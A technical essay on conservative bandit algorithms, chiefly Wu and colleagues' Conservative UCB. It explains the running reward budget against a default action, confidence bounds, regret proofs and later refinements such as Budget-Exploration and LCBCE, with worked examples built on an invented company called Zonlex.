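# Safe exploration with a reward budget: earning slack from a default action and spending it on uncertain ones

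## The default action, the budget and the constraint

Safe exploration with a reward budget is a way of trying unfamiliar actions without ever falling far behind a familiar one. An agent has a default action that earns an acceptable reward. It plays the default to build up a margin and tries another action only when the margin would cover the loss if that action turned out badly. The idea belongs to decision theory and to the theory of learning algorithms, where much of the work on it is called "conservative bandits".

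Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) introduced that name in *Conservative Bandits*, which opens with an invented company called Zonlex. Zonlex earns a small sum for each click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page for many years, but the manager suspects that a different page would earn much more. Zonlex needs its revenue for daily operations and cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind its current earnings at any point. Standard learning algorithms experiment most at the start, when they have the least data, so they could bankrupt the company before finding a better page. But if Zonlex never experiments, it will never find one. Wu and colleagues see the same problem in dialogue systems, educational games and factory processes.

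### Learning from one reward at a time

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the reward of the action it chose. For Zonlex, each visitor is a round, each candidate page is an action, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The company never finds out what the same visitor would have done on a different page. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the mathematics to a 1933 article by William Thompson on medical trials. The name comes from 1950s experiments on human learning, in which people played a two-lever machine related to the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The problem has n rounds, the default is action 0, and the K alternatives are actions 1 to K.

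The mean reward of an action (μ0 for the default, μi for alternative i) is its average reward in the long run. If 60% of visitors to a page click on it, its mean reward is 0.6, although each visitor yields a reward of either 0 or 1. A small number of trials can give a poor estimate of the mean. In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, a player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever has paid $4 on average and the right one $2, but the difference in their totals is a single $10 payout. With ten pulls left, the player can stay with the lever that looks better or use some pulls to check whether the other was unlucky.

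The gap of an action, Δi, is how far its mean reward falls below that of the best action. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments with a default worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, so the default's gap Δ0 is 0.1, the best action's gap is zero and each of the other three has a gap of 0.2. Regret adds up the gaps of the actions the agent has played, round by round. An agent that gives 60 rounds to the default, 30 to the best alternative and 10 to a poor one has a regret of 60 × 0.1 + 30 × 0 + 10 × 0.2 = 8. Playing the default for ever is no way out, since it costs 0.1 in every round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Learning succeeds when regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Because the sum uses means, luck in the individual rewards does not enter it. (Wu and colleagues call this version "pseudo-regret",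 to distinguish it from a regret that includes the noise.)

The agent does not know the means of the alternatives, so it works with confidence bounds: an upper and a lower limit, computed from the rewards so far, between which the mean lies except with a small stated probability δ. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the limits after m plays at

observed average ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2m ).

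Suppose that 60 of the first 100 visitors to a new page click, and that δ is 0.05. The formula gives 0.6 ± 0.14, a range from 0.46 to 0.74. The default's 0.5 lies inside this range, so the new page could still be worse. With 400 visitors and the same click rate, the range shrinks to between 0.53 and 0.67, so we can conclude at that level of confidence that the new page is better. Halving the width takes four times as many plays. Making the range more reliable has a smaller effect on its width, because δ enters the formula only through a logarithm. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens the range by about half.

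An agent that checks its bounds after every round has many chances to be misled, and a 5% risk at each check would soon add up. Wu and colleagues therefore use somewhat wider bounds, chosen so that the bounds for every alternative hold in all rounds at once, however long the run, with probability at least 1−δ. A proof of safety can then assume that this "good event" occurs, because the remaining cases have a total probability of at most δ.

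The same bounds explain why ordinary algorithms alarm the manager. The best-known rule, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), plays the action with the highest upper bound. An action with few plays has wide bounds and therefore a high upper bound, so UCB tries every action early.

### A floor under the running total

To state the manager's requirement exactly, Wu and colleagues fix a tolerance α, the fraction of the default's total reward that the agent may lose. For Zonlex α is 0.1. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions the agent plays, the conservative constraint is

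μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1−α)·μ0·t, for every t from 1 to n.

The budget after t rounds is the left side minus the right:

Z(t) = μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) − (1−α)·μ0·t.

The constraint holds as long as the budget never drops below zero. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) states the same condition as a cap on losses. In every round, the agent's total reward may trail the default's by at most a fraction α of the default's total. Both papers begin by treating μ0 as known, which is reasonable for a company with years of data on its own page. Kazerouni and colleagues caution that such data may provide little information about other actions.

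Take μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Each round raises the required total by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A default round earns 0.5 and so adds αμ0 = 0.05 to the budget, while a round on an alternative worth nothing takes 0.45 away. Nine default rounds therefore pay for one such trial. After those ten rounds the agent has earned 4.5, the default alone would have earned 5, and the budget is back at zero. Better alternatives cost less:

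| Mean reward of the action | Change in the budget per round | Default rounds needed to pay for one play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | 9 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 5 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 (the default) | +0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.15 | 0 |

Before it has any evidence, the agent cannot rule out that an alternative yields no reward. With a tolerance of α = 10%, it therefore has to play the default action for nine rounds and can try something new in the tenth at the earliest. In general, each trial that yields nothing requires (1−α)/α default rounds, whatever the value of μ0. This is nineteen rounds for a tolerance of 5% and one for a tolerance of 50%. With a tolerance of zero, default rounds would add nothing to the budget, so the agent could never build up enough to try an uncertain action.

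An ordinary A/B test that sends a fixed 10% of visitors to a new page would also give Zonlex one trial in ten. The budget allows more trials when the new page has some value. A page worth 0.4 could go to every second visitor, and a page worth 0.45 or more could go to all of them. But the agent cannot compute the true budget without knowing the means, so it needs evidence before it can run these extra trials. It relies on a certified budget, a lower bound on the true budget that it computes from its data. Once the lower confidence limit for a page passes 0.45, further plays of that page no longer reduce the certified budget. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, checks a bound of this kind before each risky play.

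The budget starts at zero in this formulation, however long the company has been running its old page. Cheng (2026) states in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that past observations improve the agent's estimates but earn it no credit. Cheng does allow an optional starting reserve, which the manager is prepared to lose. In the example above, a reserve of 0.9 would cover two trials that earn nothing at the outset. *SHPRR* (2026) uses only a fixed allowance, which caps the agent's total shortfall below μ0. Under that rule, the agent regains allowance only when rewards exceed μ0, whereas under the conservative constraint it can rebuild its budget just by playing the default.

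### Why the default is always permitted

An agent that has respected the constraint so far can always play the default next without breaking it. The proof is by induction. Before the first round the budget is Z(0) = 0. Suppose that after t−1 rounds the budget Z(t−1) is zero or more. If the agent plays the default in round t, its total rises by μ0 and the required total rises by (1−α)μ0, so

Z(t) = Z(t−1) + μ0 − (1−α)μ0 = Z(t−1) + αμ0 ≥ 0.

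The agent therefore has to check only its risky moves. Suppose it plays an alternative only when the certified budget would still be non-negative afterwards, and otherwise plays the default. Then, on the good event, every round ends with a non-negative budget, and the agent always has at least one option that satisfies the constraint.

The argument makes no assumptions about the alternatives, but it requires μ0 to be non-negative. If the default lost 1 per round, the floor would fall by only 0.9 per round, so the default's total reward would drop below it. Cheng gives a similar induction for a default whose mean is unknown and can vary from round to round, which requires the agent to know in advance that the mean is never negative. Cheng notes that without a fallback like this, the agent would have to stop whenever no action passed the check.

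The constraint applies to the running total, so it does not limit how bad a single round can be. The agent may choose a worthless page once it has saved enough reward to cover the loss. This suits losses like Zonlex's, which later revenue can offset.

### Every round, or only the last

Earlier work had limited regret against a favoured action only over the run as a whole. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) examined how guaranteeing an especially small regret against one chosen action affects regret against the others. It gave the example of a company that tries new strategies but wants to lose little if its existing one turns out to be nearly the best. An algorithm that guarantees a regret of at most B against the favoured action must, in the worst case, have a regret of order nK/B or more against some other action. This happens because a bandit agent has to play an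 action to learn about it. When an agent sees the rewards of all actions in every round, the same guarantee adds almost no regret against the other actions.

Lattimore's guarantee applies only to the total after n rounds and doesn't restrict the running total before then. This matters a great deal to Zonlex. Suppose n is 1,000, with μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1 as before, so the final floor is 450. An agent could show worthless pages for the first 100 rounds, play the default for the other 900 and finish with exactly 450. This would satisfy a constraint on the final total, but after round 100 the agent would have earned nothing against a floor of 45, and Zonlex would have had no revenue to run on. Under the conservative constraint, an agent that otherwise plays the default can show worthless pages in at most ten of the first 100 rounds.

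Both versions allow the same 100 worthless trials over all 1,000 rounds, but the stricter version removes the freedom to run them early. Early trials are worth more because a lesson from round 50 can be used for 950 more rounds, compared with only 50 for a lesson from round 950. Experiments by Wu and colleagues support this. Lattimore's algorithm, which was free to explore at the start, did very well on average regret but violated the constraint in the early rounds.

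A constraint on the final total also requires a known final round. If Zonlex stopped the experiment after round 100, a guarantee about round 1,000 would not protect it. Kazerouni and colleagues describe a manager who will shut the learning algorithm down as soon as its losses pass a threshold, so the algorithm has to stay within its limits from the beginning to keep running long enough to learn anything. Recent work keeps the stricter constraint, which applies after every round. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), for instance, imposes a floor of (1−α) times the default's score after each round in a setting where the agent displays two items and learns only which one the user prefers.

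### Three forms of guarantee

The main theorem of Wu and colleagues guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the mean rewards stays at or above the floor in every round. Because this sum excludes noise, the company's actual revenue can still fall below the floor through bad luck.

A guarantee in expectation requires only that the total mean reward, averaged over all possible runs, stay at or above the floor in every round, so good runs can make up for bad ones. Wu and colleagues achieve this with the same algorithm by setting δ to 1/n and tightening the tolerance slightly, to (α−δ)/(1−δ).

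A guarantee on realised rewards sets a minimum on the reward the agent actually receives, including noise. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) achieves this with certainty when rewards are never negative and the default action gives a known, constant reward.

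## Conservative UCB: checking the budget before each risk

Conservative UCB, which Wu and colleagues propose for Zonlex's problem, adds one check to ordinary UCB. The agent plays the action UCB proposes only if the certified budget covers it, and otherwise plays the default. In a simpler algorithm from the same paper, BudgetFirst, the agent builds up its budget by playing the default for one long opening stretch, then explores without checks. Under Conservative UCB, the agent instead alternates between building up budget and exploring for as long as necessary.

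### One round, line by line

The agent starts with K, μ0, α and δ. In round t it does the following.

1. It sets both limits of the default to μ0, since it knows that mean.
2. It computes limits for each alternative. An alternative with m plays so far gets an upper limit uᵢ = average + w(m) and a lower limit ℓᵢ = average − w(m), where the width is w(m) = √( 2·ln(K·m³/δ) / m ). If ℓᵢ comes out negative, the agent replaces it with zero.
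3. It finds the action J with the highest upper limit. This is the UCB proposal.
4. It computes the certified budget for playing J:
   C(t) = ℓ(a₁) + … + ℓ(aₜ₋₁) + ℓ(J) − (1−α)·μ0·t.
5. If C(t) ≥ 0 it plays J. Otherwise it plays the default.

The width is undefined for an alternative that has never been played. The usual convention, which Ayoub's *Optimistic Exploration in Online Learning* also follows, is to give such an alternative an infinite upper limit, so that UCB proposes every alternative at least once. Its lower limit is zero, because Wu and colleagues assume that all means lie between 0 and 1.

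In step 4 the agent values every past play at the action's current lower limit, regardless of the limit at the time or the reward received. Suppose a page has had 200 visitors and new data raise its lower limit from 0.10 to 0.12. Those 200 plays are now worth 24 instead of 20, so the certified budget grows by 4. A run of visitors who don't click can lower the limit, and the agent then goes back to the default until the certified budget recovers.

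### A run with four alternatives

This example again uses μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with one alternative worth 0.6, three worth 0.4, and δ = 1/10,000. UCB proposes an untried page in round 1, but the check fails. It keeps failing until nine default rounds have built up enough slack to cover a trial that might earn nothing, so the agent makes its first trial in round 10.

The width after a single play is about 4.6, far more than the whole range of possible means, so the lower limit stays at zero and the agent has to count the trial as a total loss. It needs another nine default rounds before the next trial, in round 20, and the third comes in round 30. As long as all lower limits are at zero, the agent explores in exactly one round in ten.

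The 0.6 page leaves this phase first. Its lower limit rises above zero when the width drops below its average. With an average of 0.6, this requires 2·ln(40,000·m³)/m < 0.36, which first holds at m = 142. (This width allows for noisier rewards than clicks. For rewards between 0 and 1, Zonlex could use limits half as wide, and 29 plays would be enough.) Meanwhile, UCB also tries each of the three poor pages about 73 times, because their upper limits are still high. The total is about 360 trials, which take about 3,600 rounds at one trial every ten rounds.

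The table continues this calculation, with every average held at its true mean. Real runs scatter around these figures.

| Rounds so far | Default plays | Plays of the 0.6 page | Plays of each 0.4 page | Regret | Regret of the default alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 3,250 | 142 | 73 | 370 | 360 |
| 10,000 | 8,480 | 800 | 240 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 11,500 | 85,000 | 1,180 | 1,860 | 10,000 |

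After 10,000 rounds the agent has barely gained on a company that never experimented. It plays the default for the last time at about round 15,300. By then the lower confidence limit for the 0.6 page is high enough that playing it offsets the possible losses from the remaining doubtful plays, and after that the agent behaves like ordinary UCB.

The true budget is much larger than the certified one throughout this period. Around round 3,600, when the certified budget is close to zero, the true budget is about 170, because the 0.6 page has been adding to it all along and the 0.4 pages have reduced it by only 0.05 a play. The agent can't use this surplus because it can't yet prove that the surplus exists. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) attribute the long spells of default play more to loose lower bounds than to the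 constraint itself.

### Limits that hold in every round

The safety and regret proofs both assume the good event, so the width must be large enough to make that event likely. Wu and colleagues model each reward as a fixed mean plus independent noise η that is "1-subgaussian", which roughly means that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Formally, the average of exp(xη) is at most exp(x²/2) for every number x.

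Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, gives the tail bound P(η ≥ ε) ≤ exp(x²/2 − xε) for any positive x. Setting x = ε makes the right side exp(−ε²/2). The noise in the average of m independent rewards is typically smaller by a factor of √m, so the chance that the average lies ε or more above its mean is at most exp(−mε²/2), and the same bound holds below the mean. This is Hoeffding's inequality for such noise. Setting ε = w(m) makes each probability at most δ/(K·m³).

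That covers a single alternative at a single number of plays. But the agent decides how often to play a page by looking at the results, so the number of plays is random, and formulas for samples of a fixed size do not apply directly. Garivier (2013), in *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications*, identifies this as the central difficulty in building such limits. The simple remedy is to cover every number of plays at once. We can picture each page's rewards as a list written before the run begins, with the agent uncovering the next entry each time it plays the page. If the average of the first m entries is within w(m) of the mean for every m, then the limits hold however many times the agent plays the page.

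The union bound says that the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the individual chances. Adding up both sides, all K alternatives and all m gives

2δ · (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …) ≈ 2δ × 1.202 ≈ 2.4δ.

The cube in the width makes this sum finite. The sum comes to 2.4δ, though, whereas the paper states that this width achieves δ. Replacing K·m³/δ with 3K·m³/δ inside the logarithm divides the sum by three, to 0.8δ. With this change, the 0.6 page in the run above would need only seven more plays, 149 instead of 142, to lift its lower limit above zero.

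The paper recommends a second, narrower width for practical use. With ζ = K/δ, it replaces 2·ln(K·m³/δ) by

ln max{3, ln ζ} + ln(2e²ζ) + [ζ(1 + ln ζ) / ((ζ−1)·ln ζ)] · ln ln(1+m).

This grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of m. The idea comes from Garivier, who groups the possible numbers of plays into blocks of exponentially increasing length and bounds the worst deviation within each block. There are only about ln m blocks up to m, so the union bound has far fewer terms. A referee for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found the double logarithm "a little magical" and asked for a proof. The published version still gives none, and its formula is too small. Garivier's theorem limits half of m times the squared deviation, but the paper's formula drops the half without doubling the other side. With normal noise, four alternatives and δ = 1/10,000,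 the chance that some limit fails is already nearly 4δ after the first play of each page. Limits taken directly from Garivier's theorem would need about 100 plays to certify that the 0.6 page is above zero, so the double logarithm still meaningfully reduces the number of plays needed.

### Why the constraint holds

Suppose the good event occurs. Then every lower limit is at or below the true mean in every round. There are two kinds of round to consider.

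If the agent plays the proposal J in round t, the check has passed, so C(t) ≥ 0. The true budget Z(t) is C(t) with the lower limits replaced by the means, so Z(t) ≥ C(t) ≥ 0.

If the agent plays the default, the true budget only grows, as in the earlier induction.

The agent plays the default exactly when the certified budget for the proposal is negative, but a negative value does not mean that the true budget is in danger. Suppose a proposal last passed the check in round 5,000, and bad luck has since lowered the limits so far that C(t) is −10. The earlier check is still valid, so the true budget was not negative in round 5,000, and the default rounds since then can only have increased it.

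This argument uses only the lower limits, so safety requires only the half of the good event in which those limits hold. The upper limits affect regret. When every alternative has an upper limit below μ0, UCB proposes the default. Default rounds give no information about the alternatives, so the limits stop changing and the agent plays the default forever. On the good event, this happens only when the default is the best action, so it adds no regret. If the good event fails, an unlucky start could push the upper limit of the best page below 0.5, and the agent would never show that page again. Zonlex would lose the chance to improve on the default but would still meet the constraint.

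### What the check costs

The main theorem of Wu and colleagues covers safety and regret together. With probability at least 1−δ, and for every n, the conservative constraint holds in all rounds and

regret ≤ Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K+1)Δ0/(αμ0) + (6L/(αμ0)) · Σ Δ0 / max{Δᵢ, Δ0−Δᵢ}.

The first sum runs over the alternatives that are worse than the best action, and the second runs over all K alternatives. L is the logarithmic factor 2·ln(K·n³/δ), or its counterpart for the narrower width. Regret does grow with time, but n appears only inside L, and one of the ICML referees complained that the bound reads as though regret stopped growing.

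The first sum is the ordinary regret of UCB. When the agent plays alternative i, its upper limit uᵢ is at least that of the best action, which on the good event is at least the best mean. But uᵢ is also at most two widths above μᵢ, because the average can lie one width above the mean and the limit lies one width above the average. The gap Δᵢ is therefore at most 2√(L/m), where m counts the earlier plays of i, so m ≤ 4L/Δᵢ². Including the current play, the agent plays i at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times. Each play adds Δᵢ to the regret, for a total of at most 4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ.

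The default rounds remain. If the default is the best action they cost nothing, so suppose that Δ0 > 0. The proof looks at the last default round. UCB cannot have proposed the default there, since its upper limit μ0 is below the best mean and some alternative's limit is above it. The agent must have played the default because the check failed. Write T0 for the number of default plays before that round and Tᵢ for the plays of alternative i. Rearranging C(t) < 0 gives

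αμ0·T0 < (1−α)μ0 + Σ Tᵢ·((1−α)μ0 − ℓᵢ).

The left side is the slack that the default rounds have added to the budget. The right side is the slack that the alternatives have used, with each play valued at its lower limit, plus the floor for one more round. The largest shortfall that the alternatives can accumulate, as calculated from these lower limits, therefore limits the number of default rounds.

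On the good event ℓᵢ is at most two widths below the mean, so the debt of alternative i is at most aᵢTᵢ + 2√(L·Tᵢ), where aᵢ = (1−α)μ0 − μᵢ. If a page is worth less than 0.45, aᵢ is positive and the debt grows with every play, but UCB plays the page only about 4L/Δᵢ² times, so the debt is at most 8L/Δᵢ + 2. If the page is worth more than 0.45, aᵢ is negative. The debt then rises while the square root dominates and falls once the linear term takes over, as the agent gathers enough data to tell that the page is worth more than 0.45. This debt never exceeds L/(Δ0 + αμ0 − Δᵢ). In the run above, the paper debt of the 0.6 page peaked at about 100 after some 800 plays and was gone after about 3,100.

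The bound 8L/max{Δᵢ, Δ0−Δᵢ} + 2 covers both cases. Summing these bounds, dividing by αμ0 and multiplying by Δ0 gives the penalty in the theorem, but with an 8 where the theorem has a 6. The constants differ because the paper's appendix subtracts only one width from the mean to get the lower limit, although the average can already be one width below the mean. Correcting this changes only the constant.

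For a bound without gaps, two simplifications are enough. Since Tᵢ is at most about 4L/Δᵢ², each alternative costs at most about 2√(L·Tᵢ), and the sum of these is largest when the plays are spread evenly, at 2√(nKL). In the penalty, the larger of Δᵢ and Δ0−Δᵢ is always at least Δ0/2, so no ratio exceeds 2. Altogether the regret is of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0).

Ordinary UCB has a regret of order √(nKL), so the second term is the regret that the constraint adds. Halving the tolerance doubles this penalty, while a longer run increases it only through L. In the worked example, the first term overtakes the second at about 150,000 rounds, if we ignore constants. The penalty grows faster if the manager also tightens the tolerance for longer runs. With α = 1/√n, it grows like √n, as the ordinary regret does. If α shrinks like 1/n, the total loss allowed over the whole run stays constant however large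 n is, and the agent can hardly learn anything.

The bound is loose at realistic sizes. For the four pages and 100,000 rounds, L is about 90 and the corrected formula allows a regret of about 41,500. Always playing the default would give a regret of only 10,000, and the idealised run in the table had a regret of 1,860. The formula gives a higher regret than the default alone until about 460,000 rounds. It is useful because it shows how regret scales with n, K, α and μ0.

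Wu and colleagues consider the version with gaps more informative. They argue that when the default is close to the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse, the penalty stays small even for a tiny tolerance, because UCB soon discards the bad alternatives and the default rounds lose little reward. But the second sum includes the best alternative, whose gap is zero, and its ratio is Δ0/Δ0 = 1. The stated penalty is therefore at least 6L/(αμ0) unless the default is the best action. The proof contains a better estimate. The peak debt of the best alternative is at most L/(Δ0 + αμ0), so its share of the penalty is at most about LΔ0/(αμ0·(αμ0 + Δ0)), which shrinks as the default gets better. Yang, Wu and colleagues later proved a penalty of this form for all K alternatives together, up to logarithmic factors, in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement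 Learning* (2021). They, too, find the peak of a curve with a square-root term and a linear term. When Δ0 is much larger than αμ0, their expression is close to K/(αμ0), so with a very small tolerance a good default helps only if it is extremely close to the best action.

### When the default's mean is unknown

A company that has only just launched its page may not know μ0, and then the agent can't compute the floor. It has to estimate the default's mean like any other, with an upper limit u0 and a lower limit ℓ0. The cautious approach would be to value past default rounds at ℓ0 and the floor at u0, but this is wasteful, since both involve the same unknown number. Wu and colleagues combine them first. The default plays contribute T0·μ0 and the floor takes away (1−α)·t·μ0, so the certified budget becomes

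C(t) = Σ Tᵢ·ℓᵢ + ℓ(J) + (T0 − (1−α)t)·u0,

where the sum covers the alternatives and the play counts stop at round t−1.

If T0 is less than (1−α)t, the bracket is negative, so a higher μ0 makes the floor harder to meet, and the agent uses the upper limit on μ0 to be safe. If T0 is at least (1−α)t, the default rounds alone meet the floor whatever μ0 is, and the agent can safely play any action. This first happens in round 10 of the example, where the nine default plays equal 0.9 × 10. The agent therefore makes its first trial in round 10, as before, and the next ones in rounds 20 and 30. Not knowing μ0 causes no delay while the lower limits are all zero.

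Uncertainty about the default's mean reward, μ0, starts to matter when the agent counts a good page's reward toward its budget. With α = 0.1, playing a page whose mean reward is certified to be at least ℓ requires 9 − 10·ℓ/u0 default rounds, where u0 is the agent's upper limit for μ0. For ℓ = 0.2, this is five rounds if the agent knows that μ0 is 0.5. If it has to estimate μ0, its upper limit would still be about 0.65 after 3,250 default plays, and the same play would require almost six rounds. The difference shrinks as default plays accumulate, and nine in ten rounds in the early phase are default plays.

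The regret has the same order as with a known μ0. The default action adds a term, 4L/Δ0, to the first sum in the bound, and the 6 in the penalty becomes a 7. The appendix again counts one width where it should count two. Correcting this changes the new term to 16L/Δ0 and the 7 to an 8.

### A guarantee on average

The settings for a guarantee in expectation, δ = 1/n and the tightened tolerance α′ = (α−δ)/(1−δ), follow from a short calculation. With probability at least 1−δ the good event occurs and the total mean reward is at least (1−α′)μ0t. In the remaining cases it is at least zero, since no mean is negative. The average is therefore at least

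(1−δ)·(1−α′)·μ0·t = (1−α)·μ0·t,

because 1−α′ equals (1−α)/(1−δ). The smaller tolerance makes up for the runs in which the confidence bounds fail. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, α′ is about 0.0999, and the first trial moves from round 10 to round 11.

Those bad runs don't affect the average regret much either. Each has regret at most n, and their total probability is at most 1/n, so they add at most 1 to the average. The order of the bound is unchanged as long as α is larger than 1/n by some fixed factor. The agent has to know n in advance to set δ, whereas the high-probability version works for every n at once.

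*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) also limits the expected loss against a fixed way of playing, but with an additive cap of logarithmic size instead of a fraction of the default's total. Under a 10% tolerance, by contrast, the permitted loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### The simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the five actions of the worked example, with δ = 1/n. They compared two versions of Conservative UCB (one given μ0 and one that estimates it) with ordinary UCB, BudgetFirst and Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, which satisfies the constraint only at the end of the run. One experiment varied α from 0 to 1 with n fixed at 10,000, and the other increased n to 100,000 with α fixed at 0.1. Each plotted point averages about 4,000 runs, so the error bars are too small to see.

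As the tolerance α approached zero, Conservative UCB's average regret rose further above UCB's. With α at 0.1, it fell nearly to UCB's level as the runs got longer. The idealised calculation for the simple width shows the same pattern. It gives an average regret per round of 0.099 for Conservative UCB and 0.041 for UCB after 10,000 rounds, and 0.019 and 0.007 after 100,000. Always playing the default gives 0.1 in both cases.

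Having to learn μ0 made only a small difference, as the theory predicts. The version that knew μ0 still did better at α = 1, where the constraint has no effect. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent that knows the default's mean doesn't have to spend rounds estimating it.

The experiments cover a single set of means, in which the default is second best and the best alternative beats it by 0.1. The plots report only regret, which shows how much the constraint hurts performance but not how often Conservative UCB violated it, so the evidence for safety is the proof. The proof depends on the confidence width being valid, and the paper does not state which of its two widths the simulations used.

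## How much must be saved first, and the least the constraint can cost

BudgetFirst makes no checks after its opening default rounds, so its safety depends entirely on how many of those rounds it plays. Calculating the number needed also shows how much regret the constraint must cause under any algorithm.

### Saving for the whole run

Wu and colleagues set the length of the opening stretch using a worst-case bound R on UCB's regret over n rounds, which holds with high probability. The best action is at least as good as the default, so when the bound holds, UCB's total reward is never more than R below the default's. Once the opening stretch has added R to the budget, UCB can no longer make the budget negative. Each default round adds αμ0, so the stretch lasts R/(αμ0) rounds.

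Ignoring constants and logarithms, R is √(nK). In the worked example, with K = 4, μ0 = 0.5 and α = Δ0 = 0.1, R is 200 for a run of 10,000 rounds. Each default round saves 0.05, so the agent plays the default 4,000 times before it first tries an uncertain action. Those rounds have a regret of 400, twice the worst-case regret of UCB.

The regret from saving is √(nK) multiplied by Δ0/(αμ0), so the constraint multiplies the ordinary regret, whereas under Conservative UCB it adds a penalty that hardly depends on n. In a run of a million rounds, BudgetFirst would save for 40,000 rounds. In a run of fewer than 1,600 rounds, the saving phase would be longer than the run, so Zonlex would never try a new page. The same happens in a run of 10,000 rounds if the tolerance is 4% or less.

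### Saving for the worst moment

Yang and colleagues point out that BudgetFirst saves far too much, because it saves enough in advance to cover the regret of the entire run. Exploration also earns reward. The floor rises by (1−α)μ0 per round, while the best action earns μ0 + Δ0, so an algorithm that has mostly found the best action adds to the budget. The agent needs to save only enough to keep the budget from going negative at its lowest point.

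Suppose that the learning algorithm's regret over its first m rounds is at most C√m, for every m at once. For bandits C is about √K. In m exploratory rounds the agent then earns at least (μ0+Δ0)m − C√m, and the floor rises by (1−α)μ0m. Exploration therefore reduces the budget by at most

C√m − (αμ0 + Δ0)·m.

The square root dominates at first and the linear term later. As a function of √m this is a quadratic, with its peak at √m = C/(2(αμ0+Δ0)). The largest possible reduction is

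C² / (4(αμ0 + Δ0)),

which does not depend on n. (An appendix to the paper prints the number of rounds at the peak upside down.) In the example C² is 4 and αμ0 + Δ0 is 0.15. The reduction peaks at 6.7 after about 44 exploratory rounds, and by about 178 rounds exploration has paid for itself. Saving 6.7 takes about 133 default rounds.

| Rounds in the run | Default rounds under BudgetFirst | Their regret | Default rounds under the sharper count | Their regret |
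|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 160 | 133 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 133 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 | 133 | 13 |

Yang and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Budget-Exploration. The printed version omits the factor of 1/4, so it saves for 533 rounds in the example, which is still safe. Wu and colleagues had concluded that an agent should alternate between saving and exploring to avoid the multiplicative penalty. Under the sharper count, a single opening stretch of saving can also achieve an additive penalty.

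The figures in the table depend on dropping the constants. The regret bound for UCB that Yang and colleagues quote is about 8√(nK·ln n), which makes C about 49 instead of 2 at 10,000 rounds. Budget-Exploration would then save for about 79,000 rounds and BudgetFirst for about 97,000, so neither would explore in a run of 10,000. Budget-Exploration's advantage appears in much longer runs. In a run of 100 million rounds, it would save for about 157,000 rounds and BudgetFirst for about 14 million.

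### When the gap is unknown

To use this count, the agent has to know Δ0, which for Zonlex means knowing how much better the best page is before finding it. A low guess is safe, because a smaller Δ0 makes the agent save more first. With a guess of zero, the saving is C²/(4αμ0) = 20, or 400 default rounds, still a tenth of what BudgetFirst uses. But if the manager guessed too high, say 0.3 when the gap was 0.1, the agent would save only 2.9, and its total could fall 3.8 below the floor.

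LCBCE ("lower confidence bound for conservative exploration"), the second algorithm of Yang and colleagues, doesn't use Δ0. It works with any learning algorithm that supplies a lower limit ℓ on the mean reward of each of its choices. Suppose the agent has played the default T0 times. It considers all exploratory rounds so far, together with the one that the learning algorithm now proposes, and explores if

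Σ ((1−α)μ0 − ℓ) ≤ αμ0·T0.

In other words, the default rounds must have saved at least as much as exploration can have used, judging by the current limits. The paper's definition uses the highest value that the left side has reached in any exploratory round. This doesn't change the decisions, since every earlier value passed the same check when the savings were no larger. (Line 6 of the printed pseudocode has a different inequality, under which larger savings would make the agent less willing to explore. The condition given here follows the paper's text.)

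With UCB as the learning algorithm, this is the check of Conservative UCB with its terms rearranged. Yang and colleagues say as much about the whole field: earlier papers use the same template, and the difference lies in how they count the default rounds. In the new count, the agent has to cover the regret of its exploration and also the distance between the true means and their lower limits. If each is at most C√m, exploration appears to cost at most

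2C√m − (αμ0 + Δ0)·m,

which peaks at C²/(αμ0+Δ0). This is four times the earlier peak, so the agent plays the default at most about 533 times in the example. Δ0 appears in the analysis but not in the algorithm, because the agent discovers the better action from its data.

For these numbers, guessing a gap of zero gives a better guarantee of 400 rounds. LCBCE's guarantee is better when the gap Δ0 is more than three times αμ0, which here means above 0.15. Both figures again omit constants and logarithms. With the simple confidence width, the idealised run of Conservative UCB took about 11,500 default rounds.

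*Conservative Dueling Bandits* uses similar reasoning for an agent that displays two items at a time, and its penalty does not grow with the length of the run either. The penalty has (αs)² in the denominator, where s is the lowest score the default can have, so it resembles the count for a gap of zero. When the budget is short, the algorithm shows the default next to a second item chosen for the information it provides, because showing the default against itself would provide none. The constraint scores each pair by its better item, so this is always safe, whereas an agent that plays one action at a time cannot try another item while playing the default.

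### Why some cost is unavoidable

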